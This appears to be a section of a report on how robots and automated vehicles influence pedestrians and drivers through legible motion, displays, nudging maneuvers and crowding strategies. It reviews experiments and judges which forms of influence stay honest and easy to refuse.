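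The legibility of a motion also depends on where the observer stands. An arm that swings to the right is easy to read from above, but someone watching from the side may barely see the swing. Nikolaidis and colleagues account for this by projecting the path and the goals onto a flat image of what the observer sees, then calculating legibility in that image. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so the arm exaggerates its motion upward instead of to the right. Viewers of a simulated arm guessed the goal correctly 44 percent of the time when the motion suited their viewpoint, and 20 percent when it did not.

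Exaggerating motion achieves nothing where the path is hidden, so the planner makes its detours where viewers can see them. But tailored motion can still mislead. In another test, a dot moved upward to show it was heading for the farther goal, then came down to reach it, and several viewers thought it had changed its mind. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, also found that legibility depends on the viewing angle and on how much of the motion people have seen. They criticize the usual practice of judging a method by a single path, because a method that works between two points may do worse between others.

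*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner meant to make a restaurant robot's goal legible to the customer it is serving. The planner penalizes paths that seem to lead to another table, and ignores stretches outside the customer's field of view. In an online study, 132 people watched recordings of a simulated robot and said whom it was approaching. On a scale where 1 means that everyone guesses correctly throughout, the legible paths scored between 0.75 and 0.85, and ordinary paths between 0.5 and 0.6. The legible paths had an advantage in the first half, but it had disappeared by the third quarter, when the robot's target was easier to tell anyway.

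Amirian and colleagues note earlier evidence that a path tailored to one observer can be harder for others to read. In a restaurant, the other diners only have to wait to learn whom the robot is serving. In a corridor, a robot that moves left to show one person it will pass on that side may be moving toward someone stepping out of a door. That person needs the signal more, but a planner that optimizes for a single observer may give them a worse one.

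### Lights and displays on vehicles

Vehicles can also signal with lights, text or sound. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on such signals. Researchers broadly agree on using simple visual cues to show what the vehicle is about to do, but still disagree about whether vehicles need them. Pedestrians mainly go by whether a car slows, stops or edges forward, and in early trials they did much the same when they saw no driver.

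Waymo has tried a roof display, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Most publicly documented driverless cars in China seem to have no special display.

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that displays are especially useful when a vehicle is moving slowly or its intention is hard to see. Tran and colleagues cite a review that found clear benefits in virtual reality but more mixed results with physical prototypes. Study participants may also be told what a signal means, which a pedestrian on a street would have to work out. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study, the researchers told participants in advance that a strip of lights would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross.

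Displays on several cars at once can cause problems for pedestrians. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street in front of two lanes of automated cars. Some cars described their own behavior ("Braking"), while others gave pedestrians an instruction ("Walk"). The descriptions took more attention and drew people's eyes to cars in the other lane, but the instructions caused more misjudgments when only one lane of cars gave way. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked and waited unusually briefly, so this measures risky behavior, not necessarily false belief.

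Signaling is defined as giving true information about what the machine will do, so of the displays "Braking" and "Walk", only "Braking" is a pure signal. A car can report its own braking accurately, but whether it is safe to walk depends on every other car on the road, including ones that its sensors may not detect. A car that displays "Walk" makes part of the pedestrian's decision for them, and may make it wrongly.

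### Why a true signal is easiest to justify

A true signal gives people a fact relevant to their decision and lets them decide what to do. Frightening people would also clear a corridor, but it would work even if they had no good reason to move.

The legibility score reflects this difference because it rises only when the observer gives more probability to G_R, the robot's real goal. A planner that maximizes this score would therefore pass the test for carelessness in Klenk's sense, which the 2016 driving planner fails. If a simulated observer learned nothing from an exaggerated path, the planner would gain no legibility from the detour and would go straight. However, this protection is weak, because a designer can use the same formula to mislead people by replacing G_R with a false goal.

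A signal also lets people intervene before a machine makes a mistake, but it leaves the choice to them, and they don't always choose well. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that sorted colored shapes, and could push the arm toward the right hole. One version of the robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of trials, and the other in 25 percent. People more often withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot and made more unnecessary ones to the better robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and the worse one too little.

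### Does a signal exploit people's expectations?

Exaggeration works because people assume that robots move efficiently, and an exaggerating robot doesn't. One could object that the robot tricks people into a true belief, like someone who gives a bad argument for a correct conclusion.

A useful check is whether the method still works on people who know about it. A feint fails once the pedestrian knows that the robot feints. An exaggerated path keeps working, because a person who knows how the planner works also knows that the robot swings right to show that it is going right. Explaining the method on a poster in the lobby would make the robot easier to read. The same is true of a car that backs up at an intersection to invite another driver to go, provided the car really will wait.

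This defense fits the distracted walkers less well. They may have responded to the robot without thinking about its intentions, and so without treating the signal as a reason. But nothing prevented them from looking up, and they would then have seen that the robot was doing what its motion suggested. People constantly adjust to one another this way on a busy sidewalk. The case would be different if the designer had chosen the signal because it worked better on people who weren't paying attention.

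### When an announcement becomes a demand

A robot that drives down the middle of a corridor can make its plan legible through its motion and deceive nobody, yet still force everyone to get out of the way. More legible motion would only make that demand clearer. In a narrow space, the party that visibly commits first often gets the space, because the other must then yield to avoid a collision.

This objection is right that truth is not enough. Whether an announcement is a demand depends on what the machine will do if the person ignores it and on what the person was entitled to beforehand. "I'll pass on your left, and I'll wait if you stay where you are" leaves the person free to choose how to respond. "I'm coming through" does not, unless the machine has the right of way and the person can easily let it pass. A machine that says this without the right of way is crowding the person, even though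 it gives notice first.

The fixed-side program is a mild example, because it chose a side at random, signaled it, and left the walker to adapt. Even with Social Momentum, people did 77 percent of the avoiding. Better signals made avoiding the robot easier but didn't divide the work evenly. To find out whether a signal has turned into a demand, designers should therefore measure who moves as well as how quickly people understand the robot.

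The corridor robot has to start braking 3.4 m from an oncoming walker, about 1.6 seconds before they would meet. In Goyal and colleagues' first study, people took until about that point to settle an encounter under the best program. If the corridor robot's signal worked no faster, the robot would often have to brake for people who were just about to step aside. The robot should signal earlier or drive more slowly, so that people have time to respond before it has to brake.

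### People who cannot perceive the signal

Blind pedestrians cannot see signals such as a blinking light or a swing to the left. Research has largely neglected such cases. Tran and colleagues found 424 publications that studied pedestrians, but only 11 that focused on differences in mobility, senses or cognition. *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) cites a finding that people with impaired vision preferred clear speech to other signals. Many deaf people cannot hear speech, and *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) examines both visual and auditory signals for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

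Using motion, light and speech together would reach more people, but each added signal has a drawback. A spoken message reaches everyone within earshot, including people the robot isn't addressing, and several talking vehicles at one crossing could confuse a blind pedestrian, much as several displays confused the participants in Ye and colleagues' experiment. No combination will work for everybody, because a toddler, for example, may see and hear the robot and still not understand it.

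An unperceived signal does harm only if the machine treats it as received and drives on. The corridor robot usually can't tell whether a person has decided not to move or doesn't know the robot is there, but it doesn't need to, because the person is entitled to the same half meter either way. Until the person starts to make room, the robot should behave as if it had given no signal.

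## Nudging by small maneuvers

Unlike a signal, a nudge need not give people new information. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines it as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without ruling out any option or changing economic incentives much. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a ban removes an option. In the book's main example, Carolyn, an imaginary director of school food services, finds that rearranging the dishes raises or lowers consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent.

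Thaler and Sunstein contrast real people with "Econs," perfectly rational choosers who respond to prices but ignore the order of dishes in a cafeteria. A nudge influences real people but would not influence an Econ. The term is awkward to apply to vehicles because a car that slows down gives others more time to turn in front of it. An Econ would respond to the extra time, so only the influence beyond that response is a nudge in the original sense.

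The definition of a nudge limits the burden of refusing it but not the harm that can come from following it. Following a nudge in a cafeteria means eating carrots, but at an intersection it can mean driving in front of a moving car.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

The best-known defense of nudging is that some influence is unavoidable. Carolyn, for example, has to put something at eye level. Thaler (2008) says in *Master Class 2008*, "It's impossible not to meddle," so one may as well meddle in a good way. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, discusses a related defense, that nudges only replace existing influences with others of the same kind.

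Critics reply that it matters whether the influence is intentional. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, argue that deliberately shaping someone's choice imposes one agent's will on another, even if the person would have chosen just as badly without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a job applicant who bumps a rival off a crowded subway car supports them only in part. The rival misses an interview, while a child nudged into taking carrots loses nothing comparable, so the example doesn't show that intentional influence is wrong when it is harmless.

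*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) defends a narrower version of the argument. Suppose Carolyn can predict what cafeteria customers will choose under every arrangement, including the current one. She then knowingly picks an outcome even if she changes nothing, so leaving the cafeteria alone is no more innocent than changing it. Naïve Bill knows the effect of only one arrangement. He can avoid knowingly picking an outcome by not using that arrangement, so customers can fairly complain if he uses it. Ivanković and Moles conclude only that a designer with Carolyn's knowledge does nothing wrong merely by arranging things for their effect. People can still object to the effect she chose.

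This argument is weaker on the road than in a cafeteria. A cafeteria has no normal order of dishes, but drivers expect a car with the right of way to keep going at about the same speed, and they interpret anything else it does in light of that expectation. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports data in which pedestrians started crossing earlier when an approaching car began braking earlier and stopped farther away. A car that slows briefly to influence people is using a cue they normally take to mean that the driver is yielding.

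Some philosophers judge whether a nudge is manipulative by the psychological mechanism it uses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which mechanisms are manipulative. Others emphasize openness. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, holds that a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely when its designer has legitimate ends and the nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish being able to see a nudge from being able to resist it. For example, someone who doesn't notice that the fruit is at eye level can still easily reach for the cake.

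Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises the worry that people can reason well while being nudged, and a designer can use that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. Being open about the nudge doesn't remove this worry. A driver who sees a car slow down and sensibly turns may be doing what the car's operator wanted.

### An oncoming car that slows for a second

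Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested such a maneuver in a driving simulator. Nineteen people aged 22 to 28, sixteen of them men, drove through a virtual city and stopped behind a truck at each intersection where they had to turn left. When the truck pulled away, they saw an oncoming automated car 80 m away. The car had the right of way, but they could either turn in front of it ("Go") or wait for it to pass ("Stay").

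The car approached at either 17.8 m/s, which would bring it to the intersection in 4.5 seconds, or 14.5 m/s, which would take 5.5 seconds. After a quarter of a second, it followed one of five scripts. In the slowing nudge, it braked at 4 m/s² for one second, then returned to its original speed over the next second. The speeding-up nudge was the reverse. In two longer maneuvers, it braked or accelerated for two seconds and kept its new speed. In the fifth script, its speed never changed. Each driver met every combination of approach and script 20 times, for 3,800 decisions in all.

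The table gives each maneuver's coefficient in the statistical model of Go decisions. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients for a driver of average boldness.

| The car's maneuver | Coefficient | Turns in front of faster car | Turns in front of slower car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | (reference) | 25% | 67% |
| Slows for a second, then recovers | 0.50 | 35% | 77% |
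| Speeds up for a second, then recovers | −0.13 | 22% | 64% |
| Brakes for two seconds | 1.50 | 60% | 90% |
| Accelerates for two seconds | −0.78 | 13% | 48% |

The slowing nudge multiplied the odds of turning by about 1.65 (e^0.50). The speeding-up nudge had no detectable effect, as its coefficient was smaller than its standard error of 0.14. A designer worried about collisions would want hesitant drivers to wait, but the only subtle maneuver that had a detectable effect led more of them to turn in front of the car.

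Drivers could also press a button whenever the car seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive." They complained most about the long braking, mostly when they had chosen to wait. The long braking multiplied the odds of a complaint by about 30, while the slowing nudge roughly doubled them. The long braking also made people slower to decide to turn, but the nudge did not.

A similar nudge failed in an experiment on overtaking, reported in *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024). In a simulator, 30 drivers decided whether to overtake a slow car on a rural road while another car approached from 240 or 280 m away. The oncoming car sometimes braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds and then regained its speed. Neither braking rate detectably changed how often people overtook or how quickly they decided. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that drivers couldn't see the change in speed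 at that distance, or that the simulator's screen was too coarse to show it.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The harder braking held the oncoming car back by 20 m, which gave drivers an extra 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. Their response to differences in the initial gap suggests that this extra time should have produced a coefficient of about 0.12 to 0.24. The measured coefficient was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.10. Even so, an operator who moved this nudge from intersections to rural roads would resemble Naïve Bill more than Carolyn.

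### How the decision builds up

Zgonnikov and colleagues explain their results with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total x changes at the rate

dx/dt = s(t) + ε(t)

where s(t) is the evidence at that moment and ε(t) is random noise. When x reaches an upper boundary, the driver goes, and when it reaches a lower one, the driver stays. The evidence depends on the gap:

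s(t) = α(TTA(t) + β·d(t) − θ)

Here d is the distance to the car in meters, and TTA is the time to arrival in seconds, which is d divided by the car's current speed. The critical gap θ separates evidence for going from evidence for staying. The fitted values were α = 0.55, β = 0.005 and θ = 6.8, with boundaries at +1.3 and −1.3.

For the faster car at the start, s = 0.55 × (4.5 + 0.4 − 6.8) ≈ −1.0, so the evidence favors staying. The evidence also favors staying for the slower car, and the slowing nudge never makes s positive for either car. People still turn because the total starts 67 percent of the way from zero to the Go boundary, and noise often moves it past the boundary before the evidence lowers it. The nudge works by weakening the evidence for staying. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the total started close to the Go boundary because the instructions always told participants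 to turn left. On a real road, where waiting may be the habit, the same nudge could have a different effect.

The researchers compared eight versions of the model, fitting each to data from the constant-speed and long maneuvers and then testing its predictions of how drivers would respond to the nudges. The best version had seven free parameters and correctly predicted the pattern of decisions, but it overestimated by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds how long people took to decide to stay after a slowing nudge. Adding a separate term for acceleration didn't improve the fit, which suggests that drivers judged the car by its current distance and speed, without allowing for further changes in speed.

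### Whether the nudge was honest

Zgonnikov and colleagues call their nudges "ambiguous by design" because each one briefly signals yielding and then asserts priority. They don't calculate how much the maneuver misleads people, but this report makes two rough estimates from their figures.

One estimate compares the effect of the nudge with the extra time it gave drivers. The car's speed is on average 2 m/s lower for two seconds, so the car ends up 4 m behind where it would have been. It therefore arrives 4/17.8 ≈ 0.22 seconds later in the faster approach and 4/14.5 ≈ 0.28 seconds later in the slower one. In the experiment, each extra second of initial gap added 1.82 to the coefficient for turning, so this delay should add 0.4 to 0.5. The observed effect was 0.50. On this estimate the nudge looks honest, since the increase in turning was about what the extra time warranted, and an Econ would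 have responded the same way.

But the match may be partly luck. The same arithmetic predicts −0.4 to −0.5 for the speeding-up nudge, which came out at −0.13, and at least 4.8 for the long braking, which came out at 1.50. Drivers usually decided before the car had finished its maneuver, so they were responding to what they had seen so far rather than to its actual arrival time.

The other estimate is therefore based on what a driver could see. During the nudge, the car reaches its lowest speed 1.25 seconds after it appears. In the faster approach, it is then 59.75 m away and moving at 13.8 m/s. Dividing distance by speed gives 4.3 seconds to arrival, but the car is about to speed up again and will arrive in 3.5 seconds. In the slower approach, the apparent and actual times are 6.1 and 4.5 seconds. If a left turn takes four seconds, a driver facing the faster car would appear to have just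 enough time but would in fact be in its path.

How many people this misleads depends on when they decide. Those who turned pressed the accelerator after about 0.6 seconds on average. At that moment, distance divided by speed gives 4.2 seconds for the faster car, compared with a true figure of 4.1, so the typical driver who turned was hardly misled. (The average leaves out the 30 percent of Go decisions in which people were already pressing the pedal before they saw the car.) The cue is most misleading for someone who takes twice as long to decide. Yet Zgonnikov and colleagues hope that such maneuvers will help hesitant drivers, who are the most likely to take that long.

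Using the model to choose maneuvers could make this worse. Zgonnikov and colleagues used it to predict how drivers would respond to stronger nudges by a car 90 m and six seconds from the intersection. In the strongest nudge, the car slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s in two and a half seconds and then sped up again, and the model predicted that 98 percent of drivers would turn. At its slowest, the car would appear to be about 26 seconds away but would actually arrive in 5.3 seconds. Drivers in the model base their decisions on the apparent time to arrival, so a planner that used the model to find the most effective nudge with the least delay would tend to pick the most misleading one.

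### What a robot's form does to compliance

A robot can also influence people through its build or manner. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table into a room where a student was waiting for course credit. A tablet on the table invited the student to answer up to 300 questions. The table was either 95 or 132 cm tall and otherwise the same. The 22 students who met the short table answered 132.9 questions on average, compared with 80.6 for the 22 who met the tall one. Students who met the short table also reported less discomfort (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale). Both differences are at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the findings need to be replicated.

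None of the students credited the robot's features. They said they wanted to help or were curious. On the hidden-influence account, the table's height could therefore count as manipulation. But the students could stop after every 25 questions, and the height didn't give them a false belief. A table must also have some height, so the argument from unavoidability fits this case much better than it fits the car. If the result holds up, anyone who builds such a table will affect how much people comply with it by choosing its height.

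Other findings don't support a simple rule. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which people complied more with a robot security guard that seemed more humanlike, but also several experiments in which a humanlike form made no significant difference. In one experiment it cites, people were more likely to comply with a robot that had no authority over them. The benefit of being short may not carry over to movement. The short table got more cooperation when it asked for a favor, but Stratton and colleagues suspected that people found their small robot easier to ignore when it needed room to pass.

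A robot's behavior can also influence people's choices. According to *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), early studies found that people followed a robot's suggestions significantly more often when it used nonverbal cues. In *Relational Appliances* (2026), a robot with a face, installed in a refrigerator, looked at particular foods and nodded at people's choices. Some participants said they had switched to something healthier because the robot "noticed" them. Others were uneasy because they didn't know what it could see or remember. For them, taking the cake came with an uncomfortable feeling that someone was keeping track, which it doesn't in Carolyn's cafeteria.

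*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* describes a game in which players decided how far to inflate a balloon. They inflated it more when a robot suggested doing so, although they knew the robot had no more information than they did. Letting players customize the robot beforehand made no significant difference. Deferring to a robot in this way is riskier when the suggestion is about where to step or when to cross.

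Some persuasive robots also make claims that could be false. In studies covered by *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), robots encouraged people to drink by telling them that most people had already done so. When this is true, it gives people information that also exerts social influence. But if the robot says it to everyone, including the first person of the day, the designer is relying on a falsehood.

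### Which nudges pass

A machine's nudge is acceptable if it remains easy to refuse and what its cue suggests stays true for as long as the person relies on it. The service table meets both conditions because a student can put the tablet down at any point and nothing suggested by the table's height turns out to be false.

The slowing car meets only the first condition. A driver who refuses the nudge waits about five seconds for the car to pass, as they would have had to anyway. A driver who accepts it relies on the car staying slow until they have cleared its lane, but the car starts speeding up after one second. In the experiment, it did so whether or not anyone was turning in front of it.

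The operator could fix this by having the car hold the lower speed until the driver has either finished turning or clearly decided to wait. Once the braking ended, distance divided by speed would give the true arrival time. In the faster approach, this would delay the car's passengers by 1.1 seconds instead of 0.22. Drivers might dislike it. The long braking in the experiment also kept the car at a lower speed, and it drew the most complaints, mostly from people who had decided to wait and then waited longer because the car was slow. A car that speeds up as soon as the driver has clearly chosen to wait would avoid much of that delay.

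The corridor robot that drifts ten centimeters off the center line can meet both conditions. If a person ignores the drift, they lose nothing as long as the robot then backs into the doorway. If they take the roomier side, they are relying on the extra room, so the robot must not drift back until they have passed.

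## Crowding people until they give way

A person who refuses to make room for a crowding machine loses time, comfort or safety, while a driver who ignores the slowing car's nudge is no worse off. As in the game of chicken, whether people give way depends largely on what they think the machine will do if they don't.

### Chicken at a crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to pedestrians and cars. Today, pedestrians almost always yield, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

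Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crosswalk at the same moment, and whoever waits loses 5 seconds. The pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 5 million seconds (about 58 days), and the car's owner considers a collision as bad as losing 1 million seconds. In the table, the first number in each cell is the pedestrian's result and the second is the car's.

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
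|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| Pedestrian walks | 0, −5 | −5,000,000, −1,000,000 |

If the car always stops, only the left column matters, and the pedestrian does better by walking. Each person delays the car by 5 seconds, so it never moves on a street where someone arrives every 5 seconds.

Let p be the probability that the car drives on. On average, the pedestrian loses 5,000,000 × p seconds by walking and 5 seconds by waiting. Waiting is better once p exceeds 5/5,000,000, or one in a million. If the car fails to stop once in 500,000 encounters, walking loses the pedestrian 10 seconds on average, twice as much as waiting. Because the car has made walking dangerous, a pedestrian who knows this lets it through.

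With human drivers, nobody has to choose p. Some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones, and pedestrians can't tell which, so careful drivers get through crosswalks more quickly. A fleet of automated cars that always brake loses this advantage. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians can cross in front of such cars with impunity, as long as the cars have room to stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that in the model, pedestrians yield to conventional cars but not to self-driving ones. Cyclists could take the whole lane for the same reason, and automated cars could cut in front of one another because the other car will brake.

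The evidence that people do this is weaker than the argument that they would. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, a video analysis and a modeling study as showing that pedestrians may take advantage of a car that always yields. The modeling study is Millard-Ball's own, so it can't confirm his prediction.

### A threat that the machine must sometimes carry out

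Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can watch the other and reconsider. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modeled this as a series of small games, later named Sequential Chicken. The car is y squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is x squares from it. On every turn, each of them moves either one square (slow) or two (fast), without knowing what the other will choose. The value of a position depends on the values of the four positions that could come next:

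V(y, x) = Nash{ V(y − a, x − b) }, for a and b each equal to 1 or 2

"Nash" means the expected result when each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Working backward from the crossing point gives a value for every position. If one side slows while the other doesn't, the dispute ends and the faster one goes first. If neither slows in time, they collide.

The best strategy for both is to choose partly at random. Far from the crossing, each slows with a small probability, which rises toward one half as they get closer. The chance that neither has yielded shrinks but never reaches zero. Camara and Fox conclude that a vehicle using this strategy would make progress because, on very rare occasions, it would hit someone. They call this solution "undesirable and unethical" if a collision is the only penalty the vehicle can impose.

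The harm would also fall mostly on people the threat could never have influenced, because it works only on those who notice the car and weigh the risk. Suppose a fleet drives on once in 500,000 encounters, and each year it meets 10 million people who walk out regardless, such as small children and people who haven't seen the car. It would hit about 20 of them a year.

A machine with a strict safety constraint can't use this strategy, because a rule against ever hitting anyone sets p to zero. It can still crowd people without a real threat of collision, by bluffing those who don't know that it will brake, making them uncomfortable, or being in their way.

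### Penalties short of a collision

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare collision with a milder penalty that the vehicle imposes more often. Suppose that having a car pass uncomfortably close is as bad as losing 20 seconds. To make a 5-second wait worthwhile, the car would have to pass that close to more than a quarter (5/20) of the people who walk out. A penalty less bad than losing 5 seconds wouldn't deter anyone, even if the car imposed it every time.

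The penalty in the paper is an invasion of personal space, defined using the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 m from a person, and the personal zone extends from there to 1.2 m. A robot that must stay half a meter away from people can therefore enter most of the personal zone without breaking its safety constraint. A designer could even use the constraint as a target and have the robot approach to exactly half a meter whenever someone is slow to move.

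Camara and Fox also mention horns that embarrass people and jets of water aimed at those who deliberately block a vehicle. Similar penalties have been reported in China, where Shenzhen displayed images of jaywalkers and Hubei province sprayed them with water. But they write that there is almost no precedent for engineers building a civilian system that deliberately harms members of the public, even to benefit a larger number of others. It is unclear whether the milder penalties are legal. A programmed collision could count as premeditated, so a resulting death might be murder rather than manslaughter.

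They also calculate when a pedestrian's safety depends entirely on the vehicle. Let v be the car's speed, w its width, μ the friction between tires and road, g the acceleration due to gravity, and u the pedestrian's walking speed. The two reaction times are t_car and t_person. The car can no longer stop in time if it is closer than

d_crash = v·t_car + v²/(2μg)

and the pedestrian can still get across in front of it if it is farther away than

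d_escape = v·t_person + w·v/u

Camara and Fox call the range between these distances the trust zone, where the car can prevent a collision but the pedestrian can't. A car 1.8 m wide moving at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and friction of 0.7, needs 4.3 m to stop. Someone who reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 m/s can get clear if the car is at least 11.4 m away. For someone who walks at half that speed, the distance is 17.9 m. The trust zone is therefore about 7 m long for the first person and nearly 14 m for the second. If a car uses this zone to press people, slower walkers depend on it to prevent a collision for about twice as long.

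### A slow game with a real vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the path of a small automated car 20 times. The car moved at 0.2 m/s and halved its speed when it yielded. Participants had to place one foot in each floor tile, which slowed them to about the car's speed. They knew the car would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. A passenger held down a handle to keep the car running and could stop it by letting go.

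Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the 572 recorded conflicts, and the car in 43 percent. To produce many close contests, the experimenters adjusted the car's starting point after each crossing, moving it closer if the pedestrian had won and farther back if the car had won. This pushes the result toward an even split, so the figures can't show who would win on a street.

The model fitted people's behavior best when it assumed they considered a collision only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Camara and Fox report about the same figure for pairs of people walking toward each other in a laboratory. In virtual reality, where a car could appear to run into them, almost no time saving was enough to make people risk a collision. The low figures probably reflect how safe people felt. The penalty in the model also covers having the car uncomfortably close, which may be the worst people expected from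 a car moving at 0.2 m/s.

The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterward that they were deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. Three incidents are too few to estimate how common such behavior is, but these people did what Millard-Ball predicts and kept walking because they knew someone would stop the car.

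### Robots that ask, order and threaten

A robot can also pressure people with words. The first study in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) is set in a train station. Participants imagined that they were putting luggage into a locker and blocking a cleaner, which was either one of three robots or a human. They saw short videos of each, then read what it did or said. In the mildest version, the cleaner stopped and waited. In others, it explained that it had to clean there, ordered them to step aside, or threatened to call security. It could also lurch forward and stop, then keep coming until it touched their luggage.

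After each version, participants said whether they would move immediately, move, finish their task first or stay where they were. The study had 61 participants. A second study, with 93 participants, was about a household robot trying to vacuum the kitchen. The robot's threat in that study was to go on strike.

Babel and colleagues found that friendly and neutral approaches were both more acceptable and more effective than harsh ones. They had expected people to dislike the harsh approaches but obey them more often. Orders and threats made some people afraid or defiant. At the station, politeness and trust predicted whether people accepted the robot's behavior, while the perceived balance of power between person and robot predicted whether they would move. This suggests that people may accept a polite robot's behavior without moving out of its way.

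The studies were online, so participants only said what they would do. Defying an imaginary robot from home has no consequences, which may make threats look less effective than they would be in a corridor. The station approaches also averaged only about 20 ratings each. Babel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small robot physically claimed the right of way at a door without speaking. People let it go first only about half the time, and some said it should have asked.

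People also seem to defer less to robots than to other people. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can be unfair to the person a robot works for. For example, cutting in front of a robot queuing for its owner is much like cutting in front of the owner. In its survey of 86 people, participants gave a robot more priority when they could see that it represented a human.

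This is a good argument for letting the robot keep its place in the queue, but not for letting it push, since its owner would have no right to push either. Babel and colleagues point out that people may object less to a robot shopping for a disabled owner than to one of many robots working for a rich owner. Someone who sends five robots to five queues claims more space than one person could occupy.

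### Intersections in virtual reality

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 New York drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and approached intersections that had yield signs but no traffic lights. Each driver met three versions of an automated car in four layouts, for 12 trials in all. The car matched the driver's speed so that both would arrive at about the same time. The adaptive version then used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. The "never yield" version drove through. The "always yield" version slowed down, kept moving at a low, constant speed to the edge of the intersection, and then crossed.

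The table compares drivers' average ratings of the other two cars with their ratings of the adaptive one.

| Drivers' rating | "Always yield" car | "Never yield" car |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 higher | No real difference |
| Relaxation | 0.55 lower | 0.90 lower |
| Stress | 0.49 higher | 0.78 higher |

The car that never yielded was the most stressful. Twenty drivers called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. It was also easy to understand, and one driver said its firmness made it obvious who should wait. In one trial, a driver reached the intersection first and the car went anyway. The driver rated the encounter very stressful but gave it full marks for familiarity, because New York drivers do the same.

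Yang and colleagues conclude that decisive behavior reduces hesitance, but their "always yield" car never clearly yielded. It crept forward, and drivers couldn't tell whether it would stop. One called it "pushy aggressive" and compared it to people who inch ahead to hurry others through an intersection. The experiment therefore tested creeping more than giving way, and a car that stopped completely might have caused less hesitance.

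The study also couldn't show whether drivers learn to exploit a yielding car. The three cars looked identical and came in random order, so drivers couldn't recognize the one that would yield. To exploit a car, drivers would need to recognize it and meet it again, as they might with a robotaxi that has a familiar logo.

### What happens on public streets

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested how people would react to a driverless car by hiding a driver inside a car-seat costume. In the winter of 2015, the team filmed 67 people encountering the car on Stanford's campus, 49 of them where a parking lot exit crossed a sidewalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

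Pedestrians at the parking lot had the right of way. On the first day, the car drove conservatively. On the second, it approached faster, stopped later and sometimes started again just as someone was about to cross. Some people hesitated or stopped, but only two of the 67 clearly walked around the car, both on the second day. One person was upset by its creeping, but said a human driver would have annoyed them much more. Most people were curious or excited, and many seemed to assume the car was still learning. People may become less tolerant once the cars are no longer a novelty. Most of those interviewed were also on a Silicon Valley campus, where they may have been unusually forgiving.

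Robotaxis have since run into the opposite problem. One driver in Yang and colleagues' experiment described meeting Waymo cars at hilly intersections in San Francisco. The driver and the Waymo would stop, facing each other, for up to 30 seconds until the driver went first. This is the top-left cell of the payoff table, where both sides wait and lose time.

Such standoffs provide the best argument for more assertive robotaxis. If the other driver has stopped and is waiting, a robotaxi that sets off takes nothing from them and saves both of them time. It doesn't need to threaten the other driver, who has already given way. This argument doesn't justify setting off to make a moving driver stop. A company that reports only how much faster its more assertive cars complete their trips would count both maneuvers as improvements.

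On sidewalks, the problem is more about space than collisions. A delivery robot that stops and waits for people to step aside, as the ones in Seoul did, still takes up part of the sidewalk, even though it isn't threatening to hit anyone.

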